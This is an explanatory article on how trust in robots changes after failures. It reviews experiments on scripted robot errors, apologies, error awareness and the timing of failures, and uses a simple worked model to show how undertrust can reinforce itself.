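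Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve tangram puzzles with a one-armed robot called TIAGo. A tangram is a set of seven flat pieces that fit together into a silhouette, such as a rocket or a swan. The robot placed four of the pieces and the participant placed the other three. Each person completed six puzzles, and the robot failed on purpose once in the second, fourth and sixth. There were three kinds of failure:

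- **Freezing.** The robot stopped for 15 seconds with a piece in its gripper, then placed it correctly.
- **Planning.** It put a small triangle where the parallelogram should go.
- **Grasping.** It didn't close its gripper fully, and carried on moving as if it held the piece.

Each participant saw the robot react in three ways, one per failure. With no awareness, it continued in silence. With partial awareness, it said something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to make any fixes needed. With full awareness, it named the fault, apologised and corrected planning and grasping failures itself. The researchers scripted these reactions, so "awareness" refers to what the robot displayed rather than what it detected.

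Participants rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average trust was 6.66 after the flawless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. Part of that drop was probably justified, because one good puzzle is little evidence on which to base almost complete trust, and the robot made errors with three of its 24 pieces over the session.

After planning failures, trust was higher with partial or full awareness than with none (p < 0.001 for both), and partial and full awareness did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). The pattern was the same after grasping failures. But each combination of failure and reaction had only about 18 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for full awareness.

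Partial awareness did surprisingly well, given that it left the participant to correct the mistake. Participants' comments suggest that silence was the main problem. When the robot said nothing, they were unsure whether to step in, and one thought they had misread the puzzle. After the vague apology, they at least knew that they had to correct the mistake themselves. Some enjoyed helping, as supervisors may when a robot asks for help with a hard object, but others felt that the robot was passing its job on to them.

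When the robot froze, acknowledging the error made no significant difference to trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that people took the pause for normal processing, so an apology only drew attention to it. They also write that acknowledging the freeze reduced trust, but their tests don't support this.

Violette and colleagues found a different ranking in their betting experiment. They scored each bet from −5 (very confident in the coin toss) to 5 (very confident in the robot), and compared people's bets before and after a failure.

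| What the arm did instead of binning the bottle | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle with a closed gripper | −3.40 |
| Froze, then gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 |
| Put a thermos in the trash | +0.19 |

The evidence that these failures differ is weak after correction for multiple tests (corrected p = 0.068). The disagreement with the tangram study may come from how each failure ended. The tangram robot finished its job after freezing, while the arm in the video left the bottle on the table. Of the people who saw the thermos go into the trash, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, whereas a misplaced tangram triangle takes up another piece's space. People may care more about whether the job got done than about which part of the robot went wrong.

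### The same fault or a new one

Tabatabaei and colleagues also varied whether failures repeated. Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw one of each kind. The researchers report in their abstract that repeating a failure reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than mixing failures did, but the difference in trust was not significant (p = 0.36). After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds rated the robot as less intelligent than people who had seen the same kind twice (p ≈ 0.049), but this difference was gone by the third failure.

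The experiment is too weak to confirm that different faults reduce trust more than repeated ones, but the idea is plausible. Someone who sees a gripper fail three times can blame the gripper, while three different faults make the whole robot look unreliable.

Trust also didn't fall significantly further between the second and third failures, possibly because a puzzle without a failure came in between. The researchers took no ratings after the puzzles without failures, so trust could have recovered and dropped again each time.

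Other experiments suggest that people forgive a robot only a limited number of times. According to the University of Michigan, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert found in 2023 that trust could not be fully restored after three errors, even when the robot responded to each one with an apology, denial, explanation or promise. Robert calls three errors a possible limit. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues (2023) in which trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and failed again than when it had said nothing.

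Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, found that people lost patience even sooner. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks for a wall in one task and counted the remaining bricks in another. It failed once in each task, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. After one failure, 90% would have given it another similar task, but after two failures only 63% would.

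### When the failure comes early

The timing of a robot's failures may matter as well as their number. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people guided a real robot through a slalom course. They could let it steer itself or share control with it, and its reliability dropped at different points in the run. A follow-up, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), also measured trust while the robot was moving. Early drops in reliability reduced trust during the run, but questionnaires at the end missed much of this loss.

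*Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, concludes that early drops affected trust differently from middle or late ones. The experiment had only 28 participants, 16 of whom also saw displays of the robot's confidence. People often summarise the result as early failures reducing trust more, which fits the primacy effect that Chen and colleagues found in their table experiment.

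An early failure could reduce trust more than a late one either because it causes a larger drop or because the drop lasts longer. Duration matters for one of the measures, which adds up trust over the whole run as the area under the trust curve. If a failure two minutes into a ten-minute run lowers trust by 20 points until the end, it reduces the total by 160 point-minutes. The same drop at eight minutes reduces it by 40. The tangram study can't distinguish these explanations, because the failures came in the same three puzzles for every participant.

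Lower trust also doesn't always lead to less reliance. In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reanalysed the 2012 slalom data for people who changed the robot's level of autonomy after a warning about wrong turns. Those who had accumulated more warnings trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but let it steer itself for longer (0.42). The researchers suggest that people facing repeated failures couldn't tell the robot's errors from their own and took the easier option. The robot may also have made more wrong turns because it was steering itself for longer. The researchers had made the course demanding enough that participants needed the robot's help, so participants couldn't act on their doubts nearly as easily as someone clearing a table can.

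### The robot that never gets another try

A person who stops relying on a capable robot takes on work that the robot would have done well. If they stop the robot case by case, they also have to keep watching it. In the University of Michigan's *Robot: I'm Sorry. Human: I Don't Care Anymore*, Robert writes that people may work around the robot, perform worse as a result, and even lose their jobs.

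Undertrust can also reinforce itself, as Lee and See warned. Esterwood points out that a robot that has improved after a mistake may never get the chance to show it. Violette and colleagues note that viewers of their videos saw the robot pick up the wrong object, a stapler, and then succeed, but a person in the room might have stopped the robot after the mistake and never seen the success.

The table task illustrates this loop, using invented numbers for the person. Each glass earns +3 points for a success and −9 for a break, so the person should let the arm try only if they think its chance of success is above 75%. If the arm really succeeds with 95% of glasses, each attempt is worth 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 9 = 2.4 points on average.

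The person keeps a tally like the one in the Beta model. It starts at 8 for good experiences and 2 for bad ones, so they initially put the arm's chance of success at 8/10, or 0.80. Each success adds 1 to the good side, and each broken glass adds 2.5 to the bad side because failures usually affect trust more than successes do. The table shows what happens if the arm succeeds every time until it breaks one glass.

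| Glass that breaks | Belief before | Belief after | What the person does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 0.64 | Stops the arm |
| 6th | 0.87 | 0.74 | Stops the arm |
| 7th | 0.88 | 0.76 | Lets it try |
| 21st | 0.93 | 0.86 | Lets it try |

If any of the first six glasses breaks, the person clears every later glass by hand. These interventions add neither successes nor failures to the tally, so the person's belief never changes again. After a break at the first glass, six successes in a row would raise the belief from 0.64 to 0.76, but the person never lets the robot try another glass. Over the next 20 glasses, the team gives up about 48 points.

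The chance that such a good arm breaks at least one of its first six glasses is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, so roughly a quarter of people would permanently stop relying on it because of bad luck. The example suggests that early failures are a particular concern, because after a late break the person's belief in the arm also falls, but they keep watching it succeed.

Real people are probably less rigid. Under Chen and colleagues' behaviour formula, someone with a belief of 0.64 would still let the arm try about one glass in five. If the arm broke nothing more, the six successes would take about 19 glasses on average, so the loop would slow the recovery without preventing it. The arm can also start with objects the person will let it take, as Chen and colleagues' robot did, although success with a bottle may be weak evidence that it can handle a glass.

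### What an apology restores

Apologizing is one way for a robot to get a second chance without first having to succeed. In Naderi and colleagues' delivery task, average trust was 76.5 out of 100 after a success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology, so the apology appeared to restore 44% of the lost trust. In the counting task, the figures were 74.2, 54.1 and 61.8, a recovery of 38%.

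However, the robot apologized after every failure. Without a comparison robot that failed and said nothing, we can't tell how much trust would have come back anyway as people's annoyance faded.

The questionnaire also asked whether the robot was friendly and communicated well, and a polite apology can raise those ratings regardless of the robot's ability. In the delivery task, warmth ratings returned to the high 70s after the apology, but competence and consistency ratings reached only the low 60s. Some participants said that on a noisy building site they would rather the robot just fixed the problem.

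People's ideas about the robot's mind may affect this too. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) cites another study by Esterwood and Robert, which found that apologies work better on people who think robots can have emotions.

Success seems to repair trust more dependably. After two further videos in which the arm succeeded, 95% of Violette and colleagues' participants bet on it with at least moderate confidence. People whose first video had ended in failure still scored slightly lower, averaging 3.88 compared with 4.58 for everyone else. Participants could not stop the arm, though, so the experiment shows how success can restore trust when people let the robot keep working.

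### A rare slip or a real limit

Restoring trust helps only if the robot is reliable enough. Suppose a second arm succeeds with just 60% of glasses. Each attempt is then worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 9 = −1.8 points on average. An apology that persuades the person to let the arm try again therefore gains 2.4 points per glass with the good arm but loses 1.8 with the poor one.

A robot that doesn't know whether it has the good arm or the poor one should apologise in this way only if the chance that it has the good arm is above 1.8/4.2, or 43%. But a broken glass makes the good arm less likely, because a break is eight times as likely with the poor arm (40% against 5%). To stay above 43% after one break, the robot must have been at least 86% sure beforehand that it had the good arm. With two breaks in a row, it must have started out at least 98% sure. People who won't forgive a third error may therefore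 be judging the robot sensibly.

The vague apology in the tangram study raises this problem. The robot used the same words for every fault, so people couldn't tell from them whether the fault would happen again, yet the apology raised trust about as much as a correct diagnosis and a repair. Detecting errors is still useful. A robot that can detect that its gripper is empty is safer than one that carries on regardless, though it may still drop the next piece.

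Tabatabaei and colleagues recommend stronger trust repair when a robot fails in a new way, with fuller explanations, wider diagnostic checks and more cautious behaviour. The checks and caution make sense because they deal with the cause of the failure. A fuller explanation meant to win back trust would be a mistake if the checks showed that the robot was unreliable.

In Kalluri's simulation, people trusted an unreliable robot most, at 73.2, although only 33.4% of tasks succeeded. Trust was lowest, at 38.2, in a scenario about recovering trust, where productivity was highest. The simulation is a poor guide to how often trust and performance would be so mismatched, because failures reduced trust much less relative to the gains from successes than they do in experiments with people. Kalluri attributes these smaller losses to repair mechanisms that stayed active throughout.

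If the fault was a rare error, the robot should correct it, say what happened and carry on. If it reflects a limit of the robot's abilities, the robot should say so and leave that part of the job to the person, even though this lowers trust. Esterwood similarly advises that a robot be sure it has mastered a new task before it tries to repair trust.

A robot that can't tell whether an error was a one-time mistake or a limit of its ability can give people evidence to judge for themselves. In the slalom experiments, displaying the robot's confidence didn't change trust, but it helped operators divide control better between themselves and the robot. It also increased their workload and made them switch modes more often, so Yanco recommends displaying confidence only when the robot is failing. Naderi and colleagues suggest that after two errors the robot should ask for confirmation or show its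 work, for instance with a photograph of the bricks it has counted. Checking the count against the photograph will restore a worker's trust if the count is right and reduce it if the count is wrong.
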